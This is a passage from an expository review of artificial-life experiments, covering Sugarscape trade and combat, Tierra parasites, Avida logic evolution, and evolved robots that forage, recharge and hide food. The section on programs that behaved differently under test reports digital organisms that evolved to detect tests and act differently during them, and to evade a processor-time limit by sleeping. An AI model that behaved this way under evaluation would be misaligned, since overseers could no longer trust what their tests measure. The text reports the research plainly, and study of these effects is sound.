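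Both explanations may be partly right. Some early swings remained on the larger grid even without a shared clock, as one would expect if the first generation's matching ages were part of the cause, but these swings soon faded. Long-lasting cycles may come from how the program keeps time, so they are doubtful evidence about how a population with upkeep behaves.

### Trade

Epstein and Axtell then added a second good, spice, which agents also burn every step. An agent dies if it runs out of either good. Each agent now chooses the cell that would most improve its welfare, which depends on how long its sugar and spice will each last. Unlike in the sugar-only version, an agent's own stores affect where it goes, so an agent with plenty of sugar may cross the grid to find spice.

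Neighbours may trade whenever it would make both better off. Suppose two agents each burn one unit of sugar and one of spice per step. One has 10 units of sugar and 2 of spice, and the other has 2 of sugar and 10 of spice. Without new food, both would die on the second step. If they swap 4 units of sugar for 4 of spice, each has 6 of both and lasts until the sixth step. Both live longer on the same total amount of food because each trades away units it would have died before using.

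Although nobody sets a market price, prices in the replication from the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science soon settled near one unit of sugar for one of spice. Making sugar regrow more slowly raised its price. With trade, the land supported about 130 agents instead of about 115, a rise of 13%, which is within the 10% to 25% range that the book reported for trade and lending. Kremer-Herman and Gupta found an average gain of only 3% and a maximum of 5%, and a few of their runs showed a slight loss. They suggest that the book may have left out important settings. Their version lets agents trade fractions of a unit, which should make trading easier and so does not explain the smaller gain.

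Trade can matter much more when a population is close to dying out. In the Leicester replication with two goods, when agents could reproduce but not trade, about four in five populations crashed after one generation, and most of these soon died out. When agents could also trade, about four in five populations came close to extinction but recovered and grew well beyond their original 500 agents.

### Combat

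Combat takes place between two tribes, red and blue. Each agent carries a string of ones and zeros that determines its tribe, and contact with neighbours can change the string. An agent may kill a member of the other tribe and take its sugar, after checking the risk of retaliation. Epstein and Axtell describe runs in which a separate tribe forms on each sugar peak. As the tribes grow, they spread into the low ground between the peaks, where they meet and fight.

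The combat rule also caps the reward for a kill, as Kehoe explains in *The Specification of Sugarscape* (2015). If the cap is 2 units, an agent gains less sugar by killing even a very rich neighbour than by moving to a free cell with 4, unless sugar has also regrown on the victim's cell. Epstein and Axtell ran the experiment with and without a cap, and Kremer-Herman and Gupta include both versions among the results they reproduced. There is little other evidence, because several well-known replications leave combat out. A written rule determines when these agents attack, so their wars are not evidence that scarcity makes agents aggressive.

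### Why replications differ

Kehoe found no general agreement on what the rules of Sugarscape mean, and rewrote them in a formal mathematical language to expose the gaps. For example, the rules don't specify what happens when two agents try to move to the same cell. The original program avoids this conflict by letting only one agent act at a time. If all agents moved at once, the model would need an extra rule to resolve such conflicts, and the results could change.

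The map is also uncertain. Course notes from American University point out that the book describes the terrain in words and a picture but gives no formula, so later programmers have had to extract it from the image. Versions also differ on when an agent dies. Under the rule that JuliaDynamics gives, an agent dies if it ends a step with exactly zero sugar, but in Runestone Academy's version it dies only if its store falls below zero.

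A program's code can also differ from its own description. The description of the movement rule in the JuliaDynamics example is correct, but the code looks for the richest free cells on the whole grid and moves the agent only if one of them is nearby. An agent whose best visible free cell holds 3 units of sugar will therefore stay where it is if a free cell out of its sight holds 4.

Kremer-Herman and Gupta published their code and settings so that others can rerun their experiments exactly. No one can rerun the original Sugarscape experiments exactly, because the book does not record the starting conditions of each run.

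## Tierra and Avida: programs that compete for computing time

The agents in Tierra and Avida are short computer programs that copy themselves. A copying error can change any instruction in a program, including the ones that do the copying, so the rules these agents follow can change from one generation to the next, unlike the foraging rule in Sugarscape.

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, built Tierra on an analogy with biology. Processor time stands in for energy, because a program uses some of it to run each instruction. Memory stands in for space, because each copy takes up some of it. Copying errors serve as mutations. Selection alone shapes the programs, without any goal or reward.

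### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer with room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one hand-written program, 80 instructions long, which he called the ancestor. The ancestor finds its beginning and end, works out its length, reserves a block of memory of that size, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy becomes a separate program with its own simulated processor. The ancestor runs 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one.

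The computer runs each program in turn for a short slice of time. This time acts as the program's energy, but a program cannot save it for later, so it has no store that could run out and kill it. Instead, a routine called the reaper removes programs once memory is about 80% full, always taking the one at the front of a queue. New programs join at the back. A program moves forward when it runs an instruction that causes an error, unless the program ahead of it has made more errors. Old and faulty programs therefore tend to die first.

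The computer is also designed to make errors. It flips one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in 13 to 31 copies of the ancestor contains an error. It flips bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate, and sometimes gets the result of an instruction slightly wrong.

Without a store, Tierra cannot test whether agents with erratic incomes hold larger reserves. It is a good place to test whether they economise.

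### Shorter programs

If every program gets the same slice of time, one that needs fewer steps per copy will reproduce sooner. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that the shortest program to evolve had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many. Most of the saving came from length, since the ancestor was 3.6 times as long. The shorter program also used 6.6 steps per instruction copied, compared with 10.5 for the ancestor.

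Another lineage evolved a technique that programmers call unrolling the loop. The ancestor copied one instruction on each pass through its loop and checked whether it had finished, which took 10 steps. The evolved program copied three instructions per pass in 18 steps, or six steps per instruction. Three of the 18 steps supported a separate change that doubled the program's share of processor time.

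Ray repeated some runs, changing only the random seed. Programs shrank every time, but they stopped at different lengths, such as 22, 27 or 30 instructions, and got no shorter when he let the runs continue.

Whether programs shrank also depended on how the computer divided its time among them. When Ray gave long programs more time per instruction than short ones, programs grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. When he made the time proportional to length, so that neither short nor long programs had an advantage, programs stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800.

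### Parasites and defences

Programs in Tierra cannot write over one another, but they can read and run one another's code. They find code by searching for a pattern of markers, not by going to a fixed address. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. One flipped bit can turn the first pattern into the second. The program then treats the start of its copying routine as the end of the program and produces a 45-instruction offspring with no copying routine.

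This offspring cannot reproduce alone. When it tries to run the missing routine, the computer searches the surrounding memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If the search finds an ancestor, the offspring uses the ancestor's routine to copy itself. The offspring is a parasite that takes only information from its host. It uses its own processor time and harms the host only by competing with it for space.

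Parasites are shorter, so they copy themselves faster and spread. As hosts become scarce, more of the parasites' searches fail, and these errors move them towards the front of the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey.

Some hosts of 79 instructions evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of these hosts, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely. A parasite of 51 instructions later overcame the resistance.

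Other hosts evolved a way to take the parasites' energy. When a parasite runs the copying routine of one of these "hyper-parasites", the routine keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor then makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. In that population, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only beside a similar neighbour, because each needed the next to pass control back to it. Then 27-instruction cheaters evolved, which sat between two such neighbours and captured control as it passed.

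Ray had written none of this, and he told the University of Delaware's Messenger in 1992 that he had had no idea such types would appear. But his design made them possible by letting programs run each other's code. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* describes a later Avida set-up in which the experimenters wrote the parasitism in. Pathogens run on processor time meant for their hosts, and no free-living program can become a pathogen. A pathogen can infect only a host that performs at least one of the same tasks, so hosts can evolve resistance by taking up new tasks.

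### Earning processor time in Avida

Avida lets programs earn extra processor time by doing simple calculations. A program reads in strings of ones and zeros, combines them, and outputs the result. If the output matches the result of one of nine logic functions, the program runs faster from then on. One function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 elsewhere, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001.

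Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), used this system to study how evolution produces something complicated. The only logic instruction available was nand, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. A program had to build every other function from nand, and the reward doubled with each extra nand that a function required:

| Functions | Fewest nand operations | Processor time multiplied by |
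|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The multipliers combine, so a program that performs NOT and AND gets 2 × 4 = 8 times as much time as a program of the same length that performs neither. Repeating a function earns no extra time. Programs also get time in proportion to their length, which removes Tierra's usual pressure to shrink.

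Each population occupied a grid with room for 3,600 programs, and each new program replaced its parent or a neighbour. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. No single mutation could enable it to perform even the easiest function. The shortest program Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

Of 50 populations that ran for about 16,000 generations, 23 evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more in which only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it, even though they produced an average of 21.5 million different programs per population, compared with 12.2 million in the first group.

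In a further 360 populations, one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded. EQU evolved in 124 of them (34%), compared with 46% when all functions were rewarded, a difference small enough to be due to chance. EQU evolved in at least one population for every choice of unrewarded functions. Evolving EQU therefore required rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

The programs' instructions may explain why. In one population that Lenski and colleagues examined closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler functions, so EQU evolved mostly from instructions that were already gaining programs processor time.

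Just before EQU appeared in this population, a mutation destroyed a program's NAND function and cut its expected rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two programs ever carried that mutation, but one of their offspring had the further mutation that produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on it. Selection was working against the damaged programs, and they happened to produce the right mutation before they died out. They were not giving up computing time now to get more later.

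Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, found the same need for easier steps in a system where programs had to evolve the ability to copy themselves as well as solve problems. They began with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. Pairs of programs ran together in shared memory, and a program reproduced only if its code wrote itself over its partner. Solving a mathematical problem raised a program's chance of getting a partner from 30% to as much as 100%. When the whole population worked on one problem, it could solve at most 15 of the easiest problems in the set. When the researchers divided the same number of programs among 32 problems and let the groups mix occasionally, the programs solved many more, because solutions to easy problems spread to groups working on harder ones.

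For energy budgets, the implication is that a large payment for a hard job may produce nothing if no easier job pays.

### Specialists

In the EQU experiment, the reward for a function did not depend on how many programs performed it. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues tied each of the nine functions to a separate resource that flowed in at a steady rate and was used up by programs. Suppose 100 units of each resource arrive in every period and the programs that use it share it equally. If 50 programs perform one function, each gets 2 units, but the first program to perform a neglected function gets all 100. The reward for a function therefore falls as more programs perform it.

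Populations of 3,000 programs split into as many as six coexisting types, although they shared one well-mixed space. In one community, one type lived on a single resource while another used five. To check that the coexistence was stable, Chow and colleagues turned off mutation and reintroduced each type in small numbers, and each one grew back.

The number of types was highest when resources arrived at a moderate rate. At the lowest rates, running the extra code used more energy than the rewards supplied, so programs lived on the basic energy that every program received. At the highest rates, the resources for the easiest functions could support the whole population, and one fast-copying type took over.

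*Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* describes a later simulation outside Avida, whose results match Avida's when resources are abundant but not when they are scarce. In the later simulation, the number of types kept rising as resources became scarcer. One possible reason for the difference is that its organisms' reproduction depends directly on the resources they consume, while programs in Avida can fall back on basic energy. If so, scarcity leads to specialisation only where agents cannot get by without specialising. Generalists win in the later model unless there are trade-offs, meaning that getting better at using one resource makes an organism worse at using another.

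### Theft

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave programs an actual store of energy and an instruction for stealing it. Their 16,384 programs also start as random bytes and reproduce by writing over a partner. Each program gets 24 units of energy per round, uses 1 for every instruction, and can save up to 255. The partner with more energy is more likely to run the next instruction. A program with 100 units has a two in three chance against a partner with 50. Because a larger store lets a program run instructions more often, a program that accumulates energy is not necessarily guarding against shortages.

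The STEAL instruction takes energy from the partner but destroys a fifth of it. An efficient copying routine uses 11 units, so two programs that copy without stealing would each gain 24 − 11 = 13. If one steals 10 units from the other, it gains 21 and its partner gains 3. If both steal 10, each gains 11. A program therefore gains more by stealing whatever its partner does, but both gain less when both steal than when neither does.

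Theft nevertheless stayed rare, even when programs met at random and could not remember past partners. Jha and colleagues argue that thieves drain the energy they need to finish copying, while honest programs build up reserves and run faster in later meetings. Their tests show that the loss of stolen energy before it reaches the thief is only part of the explanation. When they varied the share that reached the thief from 25% to 95%, thieves remained at about a fifth of the population. The size of each theft had an irregular effect, with thieves making up 31% of the population when they took 16 units at a time, 8% at 24 units, and 30% at 64. This pattern does not fit well with the idea that bigger thefts leave the thief short of energy.

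A simpler model suggests that the order of events affects whether stealing spreads. If programs interact first and the richer one then reproduces, a thief can immediately use what it stole to reproduce, and thieves take over. If reproduction instead depends on what each program had saved before the interaction, programs that don't steal win, though they still reproduce by erasing their partners.

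In another version, programs got free energy only when their store fell below a set level, and otherwise had to get it by doing sums. The lower that level, and so the scarcer the free energy, the more sums they solved. They could work alone or do a joint sum using a number held by their partner, which took more steps. Two programs that both worked alone got 5 energy rewards each, and two that both did the joint sum got 6 each. If one worked alone and the other did the joint sum, the first got 7 and the second got 2. Although a program could get the most by working alone while its partner did the joint sum, the populations came to favour the joint sum, especially when programs met only their neighbours.

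### Programs that behaved differently under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of evolution surprising researchers. In one, Charles Ofria, a co-author of the EQU study, wanted to know how digital organisms evolve to withstand high mutation rates. To isolate this, he needed to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster.

Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level at first but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. The system therefore did not delete them, even though they reproduced faster than their ancestors outside the test.

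Organisms can evolve to evade the test without intending to. Ofria's procedure removed every mutant that copied itself faster during the test, so the only fast mutants left to multiply were those that were fast only outside it. Suppose one mutant copies itself at the normal speed everywhere, a second leaves 20% more offspring per generation everywhere, and a third also leaves 20% more but stops copying itself when it receives the test inputs. The procedure deletes only the second. After ten generations of unchecked growth, the third has about six times as many descendants as the first, though it need not represent the test or know that it is being tested.

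Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. That helped, but the organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A mutant that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing. Since the system tested only new mutants, one lucky pass was enough for all its exact copies to benefit. He solved the problem by tracking how fast organisms actually reproduced along each line of descent and deleting any that outpaced their ancestors.

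The story cannot show how common such behaviour is. It is a researcher's recollection, with no count of how many runs went this way, and Lehman and colleagues chose it from 90 submissions because it was striking. Cicala and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a different system. In some of their experiments, a program that solved its problem in fewer steps was more likely to get a partner. At one setting, using all 512 permitted steps cut the chance to 70%, while using 128 cut it only to 92.5%. Programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer.

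In a minority of runs, the programs also evolved to tell the test from the real interaction. One memory register held zero during interactions but was usually nonzero during tests. Some programs checked it and stopped early only when it was nonzero, so they saved steps in the test and still copied themselves afterwards. This became more likely as the penalty for extra steps rose. It was enough that tests and interactions rewarded different behaviour and that programs could detect which one they were in, even though nobody was trying to hold them back.

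Lehman and colleagues describe a system that used evolution to repair software and limited how much processor time each program could use. It produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping did not count towards the limit.

### Replay without foresight

Researchers can rerun history in these systems with one thing changed, which biologists who study fossils cannot do. Lenski and colleagues could conclude that a harmful mutation helped EQU evolve because they had a record of every ancestor and could undo that mutation alone. They could also change which tasks they rewarded and watch 50 new populations evolve.

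The experimenter, however, decides which behaviors are rewarded. Programs shrank in Tierra because of how Ray divided processor time, and they learned logic in Avida because Lenski and colleagues rewarded it. These experiments are good evidence of how populations respond to a given set of rewards, but they cannot show which rewards agents would face elsewhere. *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 feature, quotes the ecologist Paul Rainey, who admired the method but doubted that it could match his experiments with bacteria, whose interactions he thought were too complex to program.

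Selection also cannot prepare a population for a danger that none of its ancestors met. It can favour a reserve only if lineages without one have already done worse. Two of Ray's populations died out after very long runs in which programs had grown about ten times longer while the mutation rate stayed the same. Longer programs pick up more errors per copy, and eventually the last survivors produced only sterile offspring.

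## Neural networks evolved to feed themselves, in simulation and in robots

Researchers have also evolved simulated animals and robots that, unlike the programs in Tierra and Avida, have bodies and a store of energy that can run out. A neural network controls each agent. Some of these networks receive the agent's energy level as an input, so evolution can produce agents that behave differently when their energy is low.

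A network's weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and in the first generation they are random. In most of these experiments, each agent's weights stay fixed for its lifetime, and only mutation changes them from one generation to the next.

### PolyWorld

*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) describes a flat simulated world whose organisms eat food that grows there, mate, and kill and eat one another. Each organism sees a thin strip of the scene in front of it. A network of up to about 200 neurons receives this image, the organism's energy level and a random number, and controls seven actions, including eating, mating, fighting and turning. Unusually, the network's connections also change with experience during the organism's life.

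Every action uses energy, even eating. An organism's neurons and the connections between them also use energy at each step. Stronger organisms do more damage in a fight but use more energy in everything they do. Each organism has two energy stores. Eating fills both and activity drains both, but being attacked drains only the one that keeps the organism alive. When an organism dies, its body becomes food containing whatever energy was left in the other store, so a well-fed victim provides more food.

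Yaeger saw several types of organism evolve. "Frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, in a world where food was easy to run into. "Edge runners" circled the border, where they met mates and the remains of earlier runners. "Dervishes" evolved in a world with deadly edges and turned constantly, which kept them from falling off.

The "indolent cannibals" of PolyWorld stayed close to their parents and children, and mated with, killed and ate one another. They were most common in early versions, in which newborns received energy without their parents losing any. Once Yaeger deducted that energy from the parents, the cannibals appeared only occasionally, in the corners of the world. They still evolved when he stopped dead organisms from turning into food, and he concluded that they benefited mainly from having mates close by. The energy given to newborns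 probably mattered more than the corpses, since a lineage that breeds fast enough can live on that energy and hardly needs to forage.

In later simulations, some organisms fled or fought back when attacked, and some slowed down when they reached food. In one simulation, organisms sought out food, circled it while eating, and followed one another in small swarms.

Yaeger described only simulations in which the population came to sustain itself by breeding, and others never reached that point. Many simulations also had help at the start. If the population fell too low, the program could breed new organisms from those with the best scores. The score rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full life and dying with energy in reserve. The program stopped intervening once the population could maintain itself, but the early reward could have started a habit of keeping reserves.

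### A robot that returned to its charger

Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), evolved the controller of a real robot, 55 millimetres across, in an arena of 40 by 45 centimetres. They painted one corner of the floor black, put a tower of small lamps beside it and made that corner the charger. They simulated the battery. The robot's real battery lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, so using it would have lengthened the experiment from ten days to about six years. A full simulated charge lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and the robot recharged instantly when it crossed the black area.

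At each step the robot scored

speed × (1 − activity of its most active proximity sensor)

where both quantities run from 0 to 1. It therefore scored well by moving fast and keeping away from walls, and it scored nothing while on the charger. Its final score was the total divided by 150, the maximum number of steps in a life. A robot that averaged 0.6 per step but never recharged would finish with 0.6 × 50/150 = 0.2. If it recharged in time and lasted all 150 steps, it would finish with almost 0.6.

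Recharging was therefore useful only because it gave the robot more time to score elsewhere, much as staying switched on is useful to Omohundro's chess robot. Networks that happened to steer back to the corner scored more and left more copies, so the behavior could evolve without the robot having to work out why it was useful.

After 240 generations of 100 networks each, the robot controlled by the best network left the charger at once, crossed the arena at nearly full speed and returned with about a tenth of its charge left, less than two seconds before it would have stopped. To rule out that it was returning on time only because it drove loops of the right length, Floreano and Mondada started it from four points equally far from the charger. The robot avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove straight there when it had at most six steps of charge left.

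A reserve of only a tenth of a charge suited this arena because the charger never moved, always worked and filled the battery at once. The robot scores nothing during a visit to the charger, and returning at a tenth of a charge takes three visits in a life of 150 steps, while returning at half charge would take five. A larger reserve would make more sense if the energy supply were erratic.

The network had 12 inputs, including the battery level and the brightness of the floor, and five hidden units between the inputs and the two motors. Floreano and Mondada recorded the hidden units as the robot drove. One unit's activity stayed low, apart from brief changes after turns, until the battery reached a critical level. It then rose steadily until the robot reached the charger. When they placed the robot at many points in the arena, the same unit's activity varied with position and heading, rather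 like a map. In those measurements it hardly differed between a full and a low battery, so its response to the battery showed only while the robot was moving. With the lamps off, the robot spent its last 18 steps driving in circles, probably in search of the light.

Floreano and Mondada repeated the experiment with different starting weights and got comparable performance in 150 generations. The task was much harder with obstacles. Robots that evolved among obstacles from the start did not learn to reach the charger regularly. When Floreano and Mondada added obstacles only after the robots had learned to recharge, even the best ones could find the charger from only a very few starting positions, although this experiment ran for almost 1,000 hours. Floreano later reported in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that populations of recharging robots adapted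 very quickly to other important changes in their environment.

The Cyber Rodents, small wheeled robots that Kenji Doya's group built in Japan in the early 2000s, had to find battery packs to recharge themselves. They could also pass control settings to one another by infrared, as a form of reproduction.

### Restraint without a reward

Floreano and Mondada suggested dropping the score and letting the robots that lived longest reproduce. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, did something close to this in simulation. They also removed the usual reset of the environment between generations, so the food one generation eats is missing when the next is born. The simulation runs for a million steps on a grid of 200 by 400 cells, with up to 1,000 agents.

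An agent starts with 3 units of energy, the most it can hold. It loses 0.025 per step and gains 1 from each item of food, so it needs one item every 40 steps to maintain its energy. An agent that keeps its energy above a threshold for 140 steps has a child, which appears on the same cell. An agent dies if it goes 200 steps without energy or reaches an age of 650 steps.

The food is a common-pool resource, like those in some studies of trained agents. In the most fertile part of the map, food is about 40 times more likely to appear on an empty cell if a neighbouring cell has some. Agents that eat all the food in a patch therefore destroy most of its future yield.

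Hamon and colleagues had to tune the settings to find a stable world, and the population still collapsed in three of the five runs. They analysed one of the two survivors in detail. Its agents first ate the food on most of the map. After that, some agents travelled in nearly straight lines and ate what they came across, while others stayed beside a patch of food and ate from it only occasionally.

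To study this behaviour, the researchers tested 50 agents from the end of the run, each alone, in small worlds with different amounts of food. They split each test into 20-step windows and measured how often the agent ate in windows when it had food in view. Nine of the 50 ate less often when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce two or three differences among 50 agents, so most of the nine are probably real.

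The agents lost little by this restraint. An agent with a full store gains nothing from another meal, and the food it leaves uneaten keeps the patch growing, which benefits both the agent and its children, who are born on the same spot. So the nine agents may not have been sacrificing anything for the group.

When Hamon and colleagues allowed reproduction during the test, agents ate more on average once newborns appeared, then slowed down again. The researchers took this to mean that the restrained agents became greedier under competition. But the average covers all 50 agents, 41 of which had shown no restraint, so it does not establish that the other nine changed.

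In the second surviving run, the agents instead stripped the map of patches and lived on food that appeared at random. Nearly all of them were travellers. Clear restraint evolved in one of the five runs, and this population survived without it.

### Foraging far from water

Bejjani and colleagues also used no rewards or resets, but their worlds were much larger, with up to about a million cells. Their agents need water, energy and biomass. Water runs downhill to the nearest lake or sea. Energy grows slowly on loose biomass, and agents use it up by acting. Biomass makes up their bodies. An agent needs a fixed amount of it to exist and must collect more to have a child, but the total in the world never changes. When an agent dies, everything it carries drops onto its cell.

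These rules can drive a whole population extinct even when no agent overeats. In one run on a beach, with sea on one side and dry land on the other, the agents that started on land soon died of thirst while those in the water multiplied. Occasionally an agent wandered ashore, failed to find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on land. By step 50,000 the loose biomass on land had nearly doubled, and the population was shrinking because too little remained in the water. The last agent died around step 185,000.

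The stranded biomass was also an opportunity for any agent that could walk inland, eat and return. Some populations had a built-in compass, which told each agent which of four directions it was facing. In one of these, agents began to make such trips at around step 150,000, and by step 200,000 they had cleared the beach. Bejjani and colleagues counted a run as successful if loose biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They ran each version four times, for up to two million steps:

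| Cells per side | Starting agents | Compass: foraged inland | Compass: died out | No compass: foraged inland | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The largest populations without a compass may simply have been dying out more slowly. Populations without a compass lasted 55,000 to 90,000 steps in the 128-cell world, 110,000 to 185,000 in the 256-cell world, and 280,000 to over a million in the 512-cell world. On that trend, a population in the largest world could easily outlast the experiment. Agents in larger worlds also cleared a smaller share of the land's loose biomass, about 14% in the largest world compared with 82% in the smallest, perhaps because more of the land was too far from the water.

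Four runs are too few to measure reliability. A behaviour that evolves in 70% of runs will appear in all four about a quarter of the time. Bejjani and colleagues therefore did more runs at two of the world sizes, 32 of each 512-cell version and 64 of each 128-cell version. Populations died out at about 25 times the rate in the smaller world as in the larger one, and inland foraging appeared at about six times the rate in the larger world. A compass multiplied the rate at which inland foraging appeared by about 35.

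The researchers tested whether a large world does better only because it works like many small worlds side by side. They compared 4 worlds of 512 cells per side, 16 of 256 and 64 of 128, so that each group had the same total area and the same total number of starting agents. When agents had a compass, inland foraging evolved in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones. It evolved much less reliably in the smallest worlds, where many populations died out.

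Bejjani and colleagues suggest that a larger population produces more mutations, and that a successful variant takes longer to spread across a large world, which preserves variety. A larger population is also less likely to die out by chance, as in gambler's ruin. A run of bad luck that would kill all the agents in a population of 100 would leave enough survivors in a population of 10,000 for it to recover.

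The starting population mattered much less than the size of the world. In the 256-cell world, populations that started with 128 to 8,192 agents converged on similar sizes within 50,000 steps. The initial amount of biomass had a large effect. Surviving populations peaked at about 1,600 agents on average when one cell in 16 started with biomass, and at about 5,400 when half the cells did. In the richer worlds, inland foraging was more reliable and extinction was rarer. Greater scarcity did not make inland foraging more likely to evolve, because a poorer world supports fewer agents in which it could arise.

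Whether inland foraging evolved also depended on the shape of the land. On an island or an isthmus, an agent that keeps walking east or west always reaches water, and inland foraging evolved in all eight runs with a compass. No such simple rule works around a lake or a channel, where inland foraging evolved in five of eight runs and the other three populations died out.

### Sight and attack

In another set of experiments, Bejjani and colleagues put agents in an open ocean and let them attack. An attack kills every agent in the three-by-three block of cells ahead, and the attacker can then eat what the victims were carrying. Some agents could see a seven-by-seven patch of the world around them, while others were blind beyond their own cell. The averages for the 512-cell world were:

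| | With sight | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16,345 | 7,323 |
| Share of actions spent moving | 26% | 42% |
| Share of actions spent eating | 53% | 40% |
| Share of actions spent attacking | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Kills per attack | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Sighted agents wasted less movement, and the same ocean supported more than twice as many of them as blind agents. The four sighted populations ranged only from about 16,200 to 16,600, while the blind ones ranged from about 5,400 to 10,400. Results with a view of only three by three cells were closer to those of blind agents, and widening the view from seven cells to nine made little difference.

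Bejjani and colleagues suggest that sighted agents became specialised predators. These agents attacked more accurately than blind ones but killed less often. Multiplying the attack rate by the kills per attack gives about 11 kills per 1,000 actions for sighted agents and about 17 for blind ones. Kills per attack is also an imperfect measure of aim. In some smaller worlds, blind agents averaged about one kill per attack or slightly more, and the researchers found that rates were sometimes high because agents were so crowded that an attack in any direction would hit another agent.

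In a 256-cell ocean with agents that could see, halving the damage of an attack made agents attack less and let the population grow. Kills per attack would fall anyway if each kill took two blows, but the drop in attacks suggests that selection had favoured attacking because it benefited the attacker. These figures are population averages, so they cannot show whether an agent was more likely to attack when its own energy store was low, as the mathematics of ruin predicts.

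### Hiding food

Several experiments on conflict and cooperation between evolved robots replaced the battery with a score for food. A robot that found nothing kept running until the end of the trial but was less likely to pass on its genes. Most of the evolution took place in detailed simulations of real robots.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put groups of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. Only eight robots could feed at once. The robots could also emit blue light without penalty, and this light had no meaning at the start.

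In one version, each group consisted of identical robots, and the researchers bred from the best groups. These robots evolved useful signals, lighting up near the food in 12 of the 20 populations and near the poison in the other eight. In another version, each group consisted of unrelated robots, and the researchers bred from the best individuals. These robots tended to light up far from the food. Other robots were still drawn to the light in 17 of the 20 populations, and the groups scored worse than similar groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

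Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined how unrelated robots evolve to stop signalling where food is. At first, the robots emitted blue light at random. Because they gathered at the food, the light was brightest there, and robots evolved to approach it. A robot that lit up while feeding then attracted rivals, which could push it away. Over the generations, the chance that a robot near the food would light up fell from 50% to about 13%. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there.

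Concealment never became complete because robots responded less to blue light as it became a poorer guide to food, so a robot lost less by lighting up. At the end, 11.2% of robots still lit up more than half the time they spent near food. A robot didn't need to know anything about its rivals to hide food in this way. Only 33 genes specified its whole controller, and selection removed those that attracted other robots.

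The food score may have made concealment more valuable than a battery would have. Every extra moment at the food added a point, however many points the robot already had. Until it needed to eat again, a robot with a full battery would gain nothing by keeping rivals away. Because no robot could run out of energy, the experiment cannot show whether robots close to running out would hide food more.

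### Sharing with relatives

The difference between related and unrelated robots follows from a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Helping spreads if

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper

where relatedness is 1 between identical individuals and 0 between individuals no more alike than average. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested this in groups of eight simulated robots that pushed food items to a wall. One output of a robot's network determined whether it kept the reward for an item or gave it to the other seven, who split it equally.

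Suppose a robot gets 1 point if it keeps an item, while the others get 4 points in total if it shares. Sharing should then spread only if relatedness is above one quarter. At a relatedness of 0.75, for example, the benefit counts as 0.75 × 4 = 3 points, which is more than the 1 point the robot gives up.

Waibel and colleagues evolved 20 populations for each combination of five levels of relatedness and five cost-to-benefit ratios. Sharing became common wherever relatedness was higher than the ratio and rare wherever it was lower. Where the two were equal, robots shared about half of their items on average, as they had at the start, but the amount varied widely between populations.

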